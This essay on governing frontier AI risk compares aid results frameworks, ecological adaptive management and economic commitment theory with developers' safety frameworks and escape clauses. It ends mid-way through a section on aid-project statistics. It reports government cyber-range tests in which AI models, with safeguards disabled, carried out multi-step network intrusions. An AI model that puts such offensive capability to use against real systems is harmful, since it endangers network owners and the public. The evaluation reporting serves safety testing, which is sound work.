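# Adaptive management and fixed plans in governing fast-moving AI risks

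## What fixed plans, adaptive management and safety commitments are

Developers and legislatures both set rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Developers publish policies on how they will test their own models and what they will do if one turns out to be dangerous, and legislatures pass laws that place duties on developers. Both have to write these rules before anyone knows what the next models can do. A text that fixes every detail goes out of date, sometimes within months, but leaving everything open to revision may mean that it binds nobody, because a company can rewrite any rule it finds inconvenient.

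People working in foreign aid and environmental management have struggled with this difficulty for much longer. Aid agencies built their projects on fixed plans and have long argued over how far to loosen them. In the 1970s, ecologists developed a disciplined way to revise plans. Their vocabulary fits AI safety policies fairly well, with some important exceptions.

### Results frameworks

A results framework is a plan that fixes in advance a project's goals, the steps towards them and the numbers by which its funder will judge it. Its commonest form is the logical framework, or logframe, a table in which each row is one link in a chain of cause and effect. An invented project to hand out insecticide-treated bednets in a malarial district might have this one:

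| Level | What the project plans | Indicator | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Buy nets and hand them out at clinics | Nets handed out | 60,000 by month 12 |
| Output | Households own nets | Share of households with two or more nets | 80% by month 18 |
| Outcome | Fewer children fall ill with malaria | Cases per 1,000 children a year, from clinic records | Down from 300 to 200 by month 36 |

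The indicator is what someone measures, and the target is the value it should reach by a date. Each step down the table depends more on people the project does not control. Suppose a nurse notices in month eight that families sleep outdoors in the hot season, while the nets hang unused inside. The project can still meet its targets for nets handed out and nets owned, but it will probably miss its malaria target. Under a strict logframe, the nurse has no authority to move money from nets to anything else.

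Aid agencies work this way partly because it suits the tasks they first took on. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Improving Development Aid Design and Evaluation* (2015), since the 1950s the field has seen its job as delivering services such as food, health care and transport. Planners took the goal as given and looked for the most efficient way to reach it, a habit from engineering and economics.

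The other part is that funders distrust people working far away. Barder and Ramalingam, in *If development is complex, is the results agenda bunk?*, quote Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US aid agency USAID, who traced most of its measurement requirements to a suspicion in Washington that aid does not work or that field missions mismanage it. Natsios was attacking the officials who had policed the agency, so his account of their motives warrants some caution. But the mechanism is plausible, because funders cannot see the district for themselves, and a number is easier to report to the capital than a nurse's judgment.

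Critics of the form disagree about the remedy. The Carnegie Endowment report compares political reform to a sailboat, which may have to tack sideways to make progress, and complains that donors plan as if it were a freight train. It also notes that flexibility is widely praised but rare in practice. Reformers of Chile's courts, for example, had to fight their donors for permission to spend money they had already been granted on a slightly different purpose. Problem-driven iterative adaptation grew out of similar complaints. It is a method of public reform that starts from a locally chosen problem and proceeds by small, revisable steps.

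Barder and Ramalingam are more protective of measurement. They think planning and control work well for simple problems in stable settings, but that most aid projects face something messier. Evidence supports the value of bednets, for example, but persuading people to use them is complicated. They would hold agencies to account for results and free them from prescribed activities. In the table above, that would mean keeping the malaria row and letting staff rewrite the other two. The proposal depends on measuring the outcome, which is easier for malaria than for the quality of a court system.

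### Adaptive management

Ecologists made a related complaint. In 1978 C. S. Holling edited a book on environmental management by a group linked to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. IIASA's summary of the book for officials, *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), criticised the environmental impact statement, a long list of possible effects that planners compile once, before a project begins. Holling's group held that nobody can foresee most of the effects, so the programme itself has to respond to them as they appear.

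Their examples are mostly of managers who could not respond. Spraying insecticide in Canada suppressed the spruce budworm and saved timber jobs, but years of it left the forest more vulnerable to outbreaks, and by then the remaining options were few and costly. In the United States, engineers diverted the Santee River into Charleston Harbor, creating a stagnant pool of salt water that trapped silt and raised the cost of dredging. The diversion also generated electricity, which made reversing it politically impractical. The group argues that a large investment builds commitment to the chosen programme, and that this commitment keeps growing. Knowing that a policy has failed is therefore of limited use unless someone has made sure beforehand that it can be changed.

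Adaptive management, the proposed remedy, means acting on a stated hypothesis, monitoring what happens and changing the action by a procedure set out beforehand. For example, forest managers might write down the hypothesis that spraying only the worst-hit stands will hold timber losses to a given level without feeding the next outbreak. They then spray those stands, count larvae and dead trees each season, and change the spraying if the counts don't match the hypothesis. Holling's group organised the work as a series of workshops with research periods in between. Managers, scientists and advocates of conflicting interests built a computer model together, used it to compare policies and met again later to review the results. The original design had to include the costs of monitoring and repair.

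The fisheries ecologist Carl Walters developed the idea further in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). He argued that understanding of fish and wildlife would come more from treating management as a continuing experiment than from basic research or ecological theory. That leaves open how deliberate the experiment should be. In *Large Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, Walters and Holling (1990) distinguished passive adaptation, active adaptation and plain trial and error.

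In a fishery under passive adaptation, managers base the quota on biologists' best estimate of a sustainable catch and revise the estimate when fish counts contradict it. Under active adaptation, they deliberately set different quotas in comparable waters to find out sooner which estimate is right. Passive adaptation is cheaper and feels safer, but managers may never discover a better policy, because a quota that never varies produces no data on what another quota would have done. Active adaptation harms whoever fishes the waters with the worse quota. It is also difficult for institutions to sustain. Walters and Holling wanted arrangements that would last long enough to measure responses that unfold over several decades.

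Both differ from merely changing one's mind. A manager who drops a policy because it has become unpopular, and later calls this learning, has adapted only in the everyday sense. A workable test is whether an outsider reading the earlier document could have told what evidence would lead to a change and who would make the change. The test matters because, by the IIASA summary's standard, a programme has not failed if its managers use the surprises to improve policy, and without a recorded hypothesis almost any retreat can pass as improvement. Usage of the term "adaptive management" has also drifted. A later review, *Adaptive management*, found that few authors define it explicitly and that many confuse the active and passive kinds.

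### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Most of the vocabulary around these frameworks describes parts of a conditional promise, which Holden Karnofsky set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and will delay releasing or developing the model if necessary. The condition is a capability threshold, a described level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. The protections are called safeguards, a term for any measures that reduce the risk from a model.

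In Karnofsky's worked example, a model reaches the threshold if its coaching could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The notes roughly define the person as someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A "substantial" chance might be anything over 10 percent.

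Once a model reaches that line, two safeguards apply. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined person from extracting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both safeguards are needed because anyone who has the weights can strip out the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot manage both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

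Nobody can test such a threshold directly, since the ideal experiment would have novices build real weapons. Evaluators use easier tests instead, such as laboratory tasks with harmless materials or written biology questions. If a model does badly on a task much easier than the dangerous one, it is probably still some way from the threshold. Developers can also leave a buffer by acting when a model appears close to the threshold in tests. So a framework defines its commitments by capability, but developers apply them using substitute tests, which become outdated sooner than the description of the capability.

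People who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can both support the promise, because the sceptics think it will require little of them beyond running the tests. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, advocates it but acknowledges its limits. In the primer, he calls work on these commitments "experimenting and prototyping" and warns that many of the tests and protections could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing for large commercial rewards. He also suggests that early commitments include an escape clause stating when a developer may set the commitment aside, for instance when a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model.

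In a second article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk at a satisfactory pace. That approach is reasonable for a prototype but fits poorly with a promise, which is valuable to outsiders because the person who made it isn't free to revise it when it becomes hard to keep.

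### What can be fixed and what can change

The awkwardness eases somewhat when a policy is separated into a goal, a threshold, safeguards and a procedure for making changes, because its authors can fix or change each layer separately. In the weapons example, the goal is to prevent people who now lack the means of mass killing from getting it through AI. The threshold is an AI's ability to stand in for an expert adviser. The safeguards are the protections against misuse and theft. The procedure, which includes any escape clause, sets out who may change the other layers, on what evidence, with how much notice and with what published reasons.

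Change means something different at each layer. A company that replaces its filter for harmful requests with a better one has kept its promise, and a promise never to change the filter would have made it less safe. Outsiders find a change of threshold much harder to judge. The developer may have changed it because the old threshold caught harmless models, or because a profitable model had just reached it, and the new wording could be the same in both cases. Outsiders can tell which reason applied only if the procedure forced the developer to record its reasons and evidence before the model was at stake.

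People arguing over flexible AI rules often confuse these layers. A critic who accuses a company of abandoning a commitment often means the threshold or the promised delay, while a company that replies that rules must keep up with the science often means the tests and safeguards, so both can be right. A policy can also fix some layers and leave others flexible. A strict logframe fixes both the goal and the activities, Barder and Ramalingam would fix only the outcome, and Holling's method fixes the monitoring and review but leaves the action open. In 2024, Google DeepMind's framework named capability levels but let the company choose the matching safeguards case by case.

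### How fast the models move

Two results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, illustrate the pace. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to measure how well AI models can carry out an attack.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small corporate network that would take people an estimated 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The conditions were easy, since the testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no active defenders or defensive tools. The model was also not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether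 the model could attack a well-defended system.

Less than eight months later, on 1 December, AISI published a partial answer, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It covers the institute's hardest cyber range, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

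The test conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits. The network had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI team responding to intrusions, some standard Windows defences were off for technical reasons, and a router setup error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

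A speed computed from this pair would be unreliable because the ranges differ, the models come from different companies, and the router error made the second test easier than its designers intended. How long the tests stayed useful is more informative for anyone drafting a rule. AISI had concluded in April that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing the strongest models, and it built harder ones to answer the same question. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

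A threshold described in words stays useful for longer than one tied to a particular test, but applying it takes more judgment. In August 2026 OpenAI gave the wording of its "Critical" level for cyber capability. One way for a model to reach it is to devise and execute novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI considers that its December results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical level. That required someone to judge whether results from a simulated network with no active defenders were good enough evidence about hardened targets. Someone with more to lose from the answer might have judged differently.

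### Headquarters, field staff and targets

Aid agencies have long argued about this kind of judgment, and their structure maps fairly closely onto AI governance. In an agency, headquarters approves the plan and answers to funders, field staff see conditions in the district, and targets connect the two. In an AI company, the directors and executives who adopt the safety framework correspond to headquarters. The researchers who test models and build safeguards correspond to field staff, since they are the first to learn that a test has stopped working or that a model can do something unexpected. Capability thresholds and the required standards of protection correspond to targets. When a legislature or regulator writes the rules, it takes the role of headquarters, with the whole company as its field staff.

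The parallel between aid and AI is weakest on incentives. An aid officer under pressure wants to report that the project has reached its target, whereas an AI developer under pressure wants to report that its model has not reached the threshold, because reporting that it has would bring expensive safeguards or delay. The developer also profits from selling the model, while the nurse in the malarial district gains nothing from unused nets. The usual argument for trusting people in the field is that they have local knowledge, but in AI the people with the most local knowledge work for the company that has the most to gain.

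The evidence that would settle a disagreement also differs. Clinic records will show within a few years whether malaria fell. A framework meant to prevent a rare catastrophe has no comparable outcome to count, since several years without a disaster could be due to good safeguards, luck, or models that were never dangerous enough to need safeguards.

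## Theory: when to bind oneself in advance and when to decide later

When disasters are rare, track records provide little evidence for or against binding rules, so much of the case depends on theory. Economists have worked on that theory since the 1970s, mostly for central banks, government budgets and savings accounts. They have found conditions under which even a well-meaning policymaker does better by giving up the freedom to decide later, and others under which giving it up is a mistake.

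### Why a good plan may not last

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once people have built there, though, the government's best course is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. If the government could bind itself in advance to refuse protection, it would never have to refuse anyone, because sensible people would not build there.

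Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when the planner makes it but stops being best, by the planner's own values, when the time comes to carry it out. Patents are an example. Before an invention exists, a government wants to promise the inventor a monopoly to encourage the work. Afterwards, the monopoly only keeps prices up, and the efficient policy would be to cancel it. Few people recommend this, because it would discourage future inventors.

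Kydland and Prescott thought that economists who understood the point about patents missed it when advising on inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only if prices rise faster than people expected. A government that chooses afresh each year is therefore always tempted to create a little extra inflation. Workers and firms expect this, so the country ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment.

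The algebra is short. Let π₂ be the policy the government adopts in the second of two periods, x₁ and x₂ what the public does in each period, and S the welfare of society. By the second period x₁ has already happened, so a government deciding afresh takes it as given. But the public chose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. The government therefore leaves out this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

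This term is the effect of the expected policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by the value of a change in that behaviour. Deciding afresh gives the best result only if the term is zero, either because people did not react to the policy they expected or because their reaction made no difference.

Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone shares the same goal and that policymakers know what their actions will do. Their argument was surprising because it doesn't depend on greed or ignorance, and this helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. It therefore applies even to an AI developer with excellent motives. Suppose a company promises to hold back its next model until it can protect the weights from theft. If the staff expect the company to break the promise once the model is finished, they will put less work into security beforehand. When the model is ready, the protection will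 still be a year away, and releasing the model anyway may by then be the best option left.

The argument for fixing a policy in advance depends on other people forming expectations about it. Kydland and Prescott contrast economic planning with a game against nature, in which the other side has no expectations. Spruce budworms don't anticipate next year's spraying, so foresters who change it lose nothing through the insects' expectations, although timber companies do anticipate such changes. Similarly, whether a filter blocks a harmful request today doesn't depend on what anyone expects the developer to do next year. The case for fixing things in advance is strongest for thresholds and promised delays, because staff, investors and rivals plan around them.

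### How much discretion to leave

The flood-plain argument favours a flat ban, but it leaves out what the planner may learn later. If outsiders could also observe the new information, the planner could write it into the rule ("no building, unless the river has moved"). The difficulty arises when only the person facing the temptation can see the information.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models this with a person dividing money between spending now and saving. When the time comes to choose, the person learns how pressing the present need is (θ), but treats savings as worth only a fraction β of their true value, so a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend. Beforehand, the person is free of this temptation and can rule out some options, but does not yet know θ. The problem is to decide which options to rule out.

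They find that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. For many patterns of need, that is the only restriction, and people are otherwise free to choose. Someone with need θ and temptation β spends what a clear-headed person with the greater need θ/β would spend. If β is 0.8 and needs never exceed 1.5, anyone with a need above 1.2 wants to spend more than any real need could justify, so flexibility in that range has no value. The best spending limit is even tighter. It is set so that spending at the limit is right on average for the people it restrains, though too much for some and too little for others.

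A worked case gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that needs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The formula then gives these results:

| Weight on the future when tempted (β) | Share of cases in which the limit binds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 86% |
| 0.5 or less | 100% |

The best rule lets a person who slightly undervalues the future keep discretion in most cases, but it leaves no choice once the person values the future at half its true worth.

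Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics beyond savings. One case is a government that likes spending more than its citizens do, where a spending cap takes the place of minimum saving. Another is people who ignore part of the good their choices do for others. An AI developer that bears only some of the harm from a dangerous release fits that description fairly well. For the developer, the counterpart would be a minimum standard of protection that it could exceed, and the minimum should rise as commercial pressure grows.

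The result depends on how needs are spread. If they cluster tightly around a few values, a more complicated rule may do better than a simple limit. Frontier AI may well be such a case, with many ordinary releases and an occasional emergency.

### Putting a price on breaking a commitment

A limit with no exceptions also binds people whose need really is extreme. One remedy is to allow an override but attach a penalty to using it. The political economist Susanne Lohmann analysed this arrangement for central banks in 1992. A government that knows it will be tempted to inflate hands monetary policy to a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds too little to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. The penalty protects the banker in ordinary times, but in an extreme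 slump the government would accept the penalty. The banker knows this and gives way before being dismissed.

The cost of breaking a commitment has to be set carefully. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observe that firmer commitments cost more to break, and they consider this a key reason policymakers are reluctant to make them.

In a hypothetical example, a developer must decide whether to hold back a model until a safeguard is ready. The safeguard would bring society 10 units of benefit. Delay would do 4 units of harm with probability 0.8 and 16 with probability 0.2. The harm might be 16 if defenders urgently need the model to repair software that attackers are already exploiting. The developer learns which case it faces before deciding. It weighs these benefits and harms as society does, but it also gains 8 units for itself if it skips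 the safeguard.

Under a fixed rule, the developer always waits. Society gains 6 in the ordinary case and loses 6 in the exceptional one, for an average of 3.6. Under free discretion, the developer skips in the ordinary case because skipping is worth 8 to it and waiting only 6. It has even more reason to skip in the exceptional case. Society then gets neither the safeguard nor the delay, so its average is 0. Ideally, the developer would wait in the ordinary case and skip in the exceptional one, for an average of 4.8.

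An escape clause can produce the ideal choices if invoking it lowers the developer's payoff by more than 2 but less than 14. With a smaller loss, the developer will invoke the clause even in ordinary cases, where skipping gives it 2 more than waiting. With a larger loss, it will wait even in the exceptional case, where skipping gives it 14 more. If invoking the clause involves no loss, the developer has free discretion.

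It also matters whether one party's loss is another's gain. A fine moves money from the developer to the public, so society as a whole loses nothing, whereas a wasted month or a damaged institution is a loss to society too.

| Arrangement | Ordinary case | Exceptional case | Average for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 6 | −6 | 3.6 |
| Free discretion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape clause costing 5, paid as a fine | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |
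| Escape clause costing 5, wasted | 6 | −5 | 3.8 |

A wasteful clause beats the fixed rule only if it wastes less than 6, the amount society gains by skipping the safeguard in the exceptional case. The probability of an emergency doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both the gain and the waste. Ambrus and Egorov show that some waste can be worthwhile, since the best savings contract can include early-withdrawal penalties that destroy money.

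Suppose the private gain rises from 8 to 20 because a rival is about to launch and whoever comes second will lose most of the market. The cost must then lie between 14 and 26. A clause costing 10, which used to separate the two cases perfectly, no longer restrains the developer, who pays the 10 every time. Competition has disabled the clause without any change to its wording. If the cost is wasted, no clause can now beat the fixed rule, because the cost would have to be above 14 to restrain the developer and below 6 to improve on the rule. One precaution would be a penalty that grows with what the developer stands to gain, such as a share of the model's revenue.

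For voluntary frameworks, the main penalty for breaking a promise is probably embarrassment, which is hard to set in advance. In a later article on what she calls audience costs, Lohmann observes that some breaches damage an institution's credibility, while others go unnoticed or nobody cares enough to object. The penalty for invoking a clause therefore depends partly on how many people are paying attention at the time.

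### When a rival does not pause

Competition raises the temptation and can also make restraint pointless. Suppose two developers are each building a dangerous model, and each can pause to add safeguards or carry on. Each cell in this invented table gives the developer's payoff and then its rival's.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **Developer continues** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

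If both developers continue, both make money in a more dangerous world. A developer that pauses alone loses its customers and removes little of the danger, because the rival builds the model anyway. Continuing therefore gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does. The developer gets 8 instead of 5 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival continues. If a developer promises unconditionally to pause, the rival can get 8 by continuing. Anthropic has made a collective-action argument of this kind about its own framework.

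A developer can instead promise, "I will pause for as long as you do." If the rival declines to make the same promise, both carry on and the developer has lost nothing by offering. If the rival accepts, both get 5. Each therefore has a reason to sign, provided that each can see what the other is doing and can resume quickly. Suppose a cheat gets 8 if nobody notices and 2 if the other side finds out in time and resumes too. Cheating is then worse than complying if the chance of detection is above one half. If the prize for getting ahead alone rises from 8 to 20, that chance must be above five sixths. Inspection must therefore become more reliable as the commercial stakes rise, just as the penalty for using the escape clause had to increase.

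The problem is milder if getting ahead alone is worth only 4, because a rushed model also endangers its maker. Each developer would then rather pause if the other does, and would continue only for fear of pausing alone. With these numbers, a developer pauses if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to do the same. Published plans and regular contact might be enough without penalties. Pausing alone can also work, for example when the leader is far ahead and its rivals progress mainly by copying it. Whether real developers face the harsh or the mild version depends on how dangerous they believe their own models are, and they disagree about that.

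Conditional promises can fail when the condition is hard to verify. Karnofsky's suggested escape clause would release a developer from its promise when an uncommitted rival is close to building a more capable model, but much of a rival's work is secret. If two developers may each resume whenever they suspect the other, suspicion is enough to end the pause, and each will take the other's preparations to resume as proof. Currency pegs have failed in a similar way, when traders who expected a devaluation sold the currency and made the peg so expensive to defend that the government gave it up.

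### Harm that nobody can undo

So far the exceptional case has been one in which waiting does too much harm. But waiting can also be valuable, if the decision-maker will know more later and cannot reverse the action. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes this argument about developing natural land. Once a planner builds, it is too late to use what people later learn about the value of the wilderness, but a planner who waits can still build. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists its three conditions as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

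Another invented example shows that each of them is necessary. A model has an 80 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 20 percent chance of doing harm of 30. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so a developer who ignores the possibility of learning more would release it. Suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the model is beneficial or harmful, but would reduce the benefit to 7. The developer would then release the model only if it was beneficial, for an average of 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, which is much better than 2.

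Waiting is the better choice here only because release is irreversible and the developer can learn something during the delay. If the developer could withdraw a bad model after only 5 of harm, immediate release would be worth 7, which is more than waiting is worth. This is one reason to treat published weights, which nobody can recall, more strictly than a model that runs on the developer's own servers. If nobody learned anything during the year, waiting would only reduce the benefit.

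Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stressed in *Quasi-Option Value* that the 1974 argument assumed information about the consequences would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption fits a developer waiting for an outside laboratory's results, but it fits much less well when people discover a product's faults mainly by using it, which is the usual argument for early release.

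A small trial may then be the best choice. Suppose the developer gives the model to a tenth of its users, learns from them, and releases it to everyone else a year later if it proves safe. If the harm is also a tenth as large, the trial is worth about 5.2 on average, nearly as good as free information. But some harms do not shrink with the number of users. A stolen copy of the weights or a recipe for a pathogen can do its full damage after a single leak. If the trial risks the full harm of 30, its average value is slightly below zero, worse than either releasing the model to everyone or never releasing it.

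Irreversibility can also count against a precaution. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, for example when equipment has only one use. Waiting to choose a rule also has an option value, because a legislature that leaves developers free this year can still bind them next year, while a treaty or a large regulator is hard to dismantle. This is a reason to start with discretion if binding developers will be no harder next year, but by then they may have more to lose and more influence over the law.

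### Who gathers the information

Gathering information also takes effort. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board may have formal authority but approve whatever its staff propose because only the staff have studied the options, which gives the staff real authority.

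In their model, a superior and a subordinate each decide how hard to investigate a set of possible projects. If the superior learns enough, she picks her own favourite, even if the subordinate prefers another. Otherwise she accepts his proposal. The subordinate's effort depends on (1 − E)b, where E is the chance that the superior will be well informed and b is what he gains if his own favourite goes ahead. As E rises, he has less reason to investigate, because his findings are less likely to affect the choice.

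The effect can be strong enough to leave headquarters worse off half-informed than ignorant. Suppose that staff would find a good project 90 percent of the time if their proposals always stood, and that this rate falls in proportion to the chance that headquarters decides for itself. Headquarters values its own favorite project at 1 and the staff's favorite at 0.8.

| Chance that headquarters is informed | Average value to headquarters |
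|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.65 |
| 61% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.91 |

Ignoring the cost of its own research, headquarters has to be informed about 61 percent of the time to do as well as if it had stayed out. This depends on the staff wanting roughly what headquarters wants. If the staff's favourite project were worth only 0.5 to headquarters, every increase in headquarters' knowledge would help.

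Staff may also withhold what they already know. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's hides information that would help her investigate, because she might use it to overrule him. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2019) starts from this tension between control and initiative to study foreign aid.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish their case from ordinary monitoring. Closer supervision improves behaviour when everybody knows in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, but it stifles effort when the task is to discover what ought to be done. An AI company's safety work includes both checking whether engineers ran a required test, which is monitoring, and working out whether the test still measures anything, which is discovery. Researchers have little reason to look for that answer if they expect executives to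 ignore it.

The model therefore gives some support for discretion inside a company, but it does not clearly support giving the company discretion towards the public. Test staff may want much the same thing as the public, while executives have 8 or 20 to gain by skipping a safeguard. A framework could give test staff real authority, for instance by letting their finding stop a release unless the board overrules it in writing. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar compromise called contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can reverse the decision, but doing so is burdensome enough that she will do it only when the stakes are large.

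### Who decides that the case is exceptional

The great advantage of charging a developer to use the escape clause is that nobody else has to judge whether the emergency is real, because the developer shows that it thinks so by paying. But this works only while the people who wrote the clause know roughly how much the developer gains by skipping the safeguard, and that gain can change faster than they can revise the clause.

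*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) extends the theory of limited discretion by letting the superior pay for an audit that reveals the truth. Auditing everybody is never best, but if audits cost little enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The subordinate may do anything up to a limit and, when that limit is restrictive enough, may ask for an audit and then receive whatever the facts justify.

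When audits are more expensive, the best rule may be to check only middling claims. The superior must then stick to decisions that look wasteful once the audit is over, which gives her a time-inconsistency problem of her own. Halac and Yared find that if she cannot commit to such decisions, the best audit rule is again a threshold with an escape clause.

In the safeguard example, a reliable audit is better than the fixed rule as long as it costs society less than 6, whether the developer's private gain is 8 or 20. A developer with an ordinary case gains nothing by applying, since the auditor will refuse. Verification can therefore work even under competitive pressure that would make a price ineffective.

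The audit makes the clause better than the fixed rule only if the auditor is usually right. Suppose the audit is free and recognises every real emergency, but also approves some share of ordinary cases. The developer will then apply every time. Society averages 4.8 × (1 − that share), which falls below the fixed rule's 3.6 once the auditor wrongly approves more than a quarter of ordinary cases. An inquiry lasting months also imposes some of the delay that the clause was supposed to avoid.

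Precise wording can make the auditor's job easier. Halac and Yared cite Germany's fiscal rule, which until 2010 allowed extra borrowing in case of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could describe many ordinary recessions. The later version allows it for natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control that have a major effect on its finances. Parliament must approve the exception along with a plan for repaying the extra debt. A comparable clause for AI would specify the kind of emergency, give the decision to someone other than the developer and set a date for restoring the safeguard.

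All these models assume answers to much of what people dispute about AI. Kydland and Prescott start from an agreed social goal, and the safeguard example sets the safeguard's value at 10 and the frequency of emergencies at one time in five. Nobody has figures like these for an AI model that could help to make a weapon. Two experts who value the safeguard at 10 and at 20 will disagree about whether a delay that does 16 units of harm is an emergency, and an audit of the facts won't settle it. The models also list every possible case in advance, whereas Holling's group started from the observation that planners can't do this.

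The theory also leaves open who should judge whether an exception is justified. Halac and Yared assume an auditor who never makes a mistake and a superior who has no bias. The developer knows most about the model but gains most from an exception. Its rivals have the expertise to check its claim, but they profit if the exception is refused. A government institute such as AISI has no product to sell, but it depends on developers for access to their models. It also answers to ministers, who may themselves gain from skipping the safeguard if they want their country to stay ahead of another.

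## Statistics from aid projects: targets set at headquarters and judgment in the field

Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that staff will stop gathering local information if headquarters is likely to overrule them, but it doesn't measure how large the loss is in real organisations. Foreign aid is a good place to measure it, because a few large agencies run thousands of projects in nearly every poor country, and several of them give each project an overall mark at the end. The agencies also differ in how tightly their political overseers control them. Honig used those differences to study whether control from above helps or harms projects.

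Honig starts from the distrust that Natsios described. The less secure an agency feels at home, the more its managers steer field staff with targets that produce reportable numbers, even when the numbers have little to do with the project's purpose. In one of Honig's hypothetical examples, an agency runs a youth training scheme with a minister who is about to lose his job. A well-informed field officer would quietly bring career civil servants into the project before a new minister arrived and sidelined it, but probably couldn't do so if headquarters had to approve every change.

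### Marks, autonomy and fragile states

The study covers more than 9,000 projects that nine agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. The World Bank supplied over a third of them. The others came from the Asian Development Bank, the European Commission, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), Japan's aid agency JICA, the German agencies GiZ and KfW, and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID). Only the World Bank published its project ratings in usable form. Honig got the rest by requesting information, negotiating, coding individual evaluation reports and, for the Global Fund, using a "back channel", as Honig (2019) calls it in the lecture slides *Navigation by Judgment*.

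Marks run from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory), and Honig converted marks from agencies that use fewer grades to this scale. Evaluators are supposed to weigh a project's relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, sustainability and impact. The average mark was 4.3, which is suspiciously high given how many aid projects are known to have failed.

Honig measured autonomy using surveys that tracked whether donors were keeping their promises under the Paris Declaration, a 2005 agreement on making aid more effective. Each agency's score is the average of five indicators and ranges from 0 to 1. Two indicators concern the agency's political position at home. One is the share of its aid that recipients may spend on goods from any country, since an agency that must buy from its own country's firms is probably courting political support. The other is how closely its payments match its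 forecasts, because political interference makes budgets erratic. The remaining three measure how much the agency lets recipient governments run projects through their own accounting, purchasing and management systems.

The last three indicators describe an agency's trust in foreign governments, but the theory is about its trust in its own staff. Honig assumes that the same fear of embarrassment governs both. As a check, he asked aid experts, typically senior officials who manage aid for a recipient government, how much each agency's country office could decide for itself. He received only 28 usable replies, but they correlated with the survey score at 0.73, and the main result held when he used them instead.

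Unpredictability is harder to measure. Honig used the State Fragility Index, which scores every country from 0 to 25 each year on the weakness of its security, government, economy and social development. The average project was in a country scoring 12.5, and the standard deviation, the typical spread around the average, was 5.

### What the regression can compare

In words, the regression predicts a project's mark from the agency's usual level of marking, the fragility of the country, and an adjustment that lets fragility matter more for some agencies than for others. In symbols:

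Yᵢⱼₖ = αₖ + β₁Uⱼ + β₂(Uⱼ × Aₖ) + γXᵢ + εᵢ

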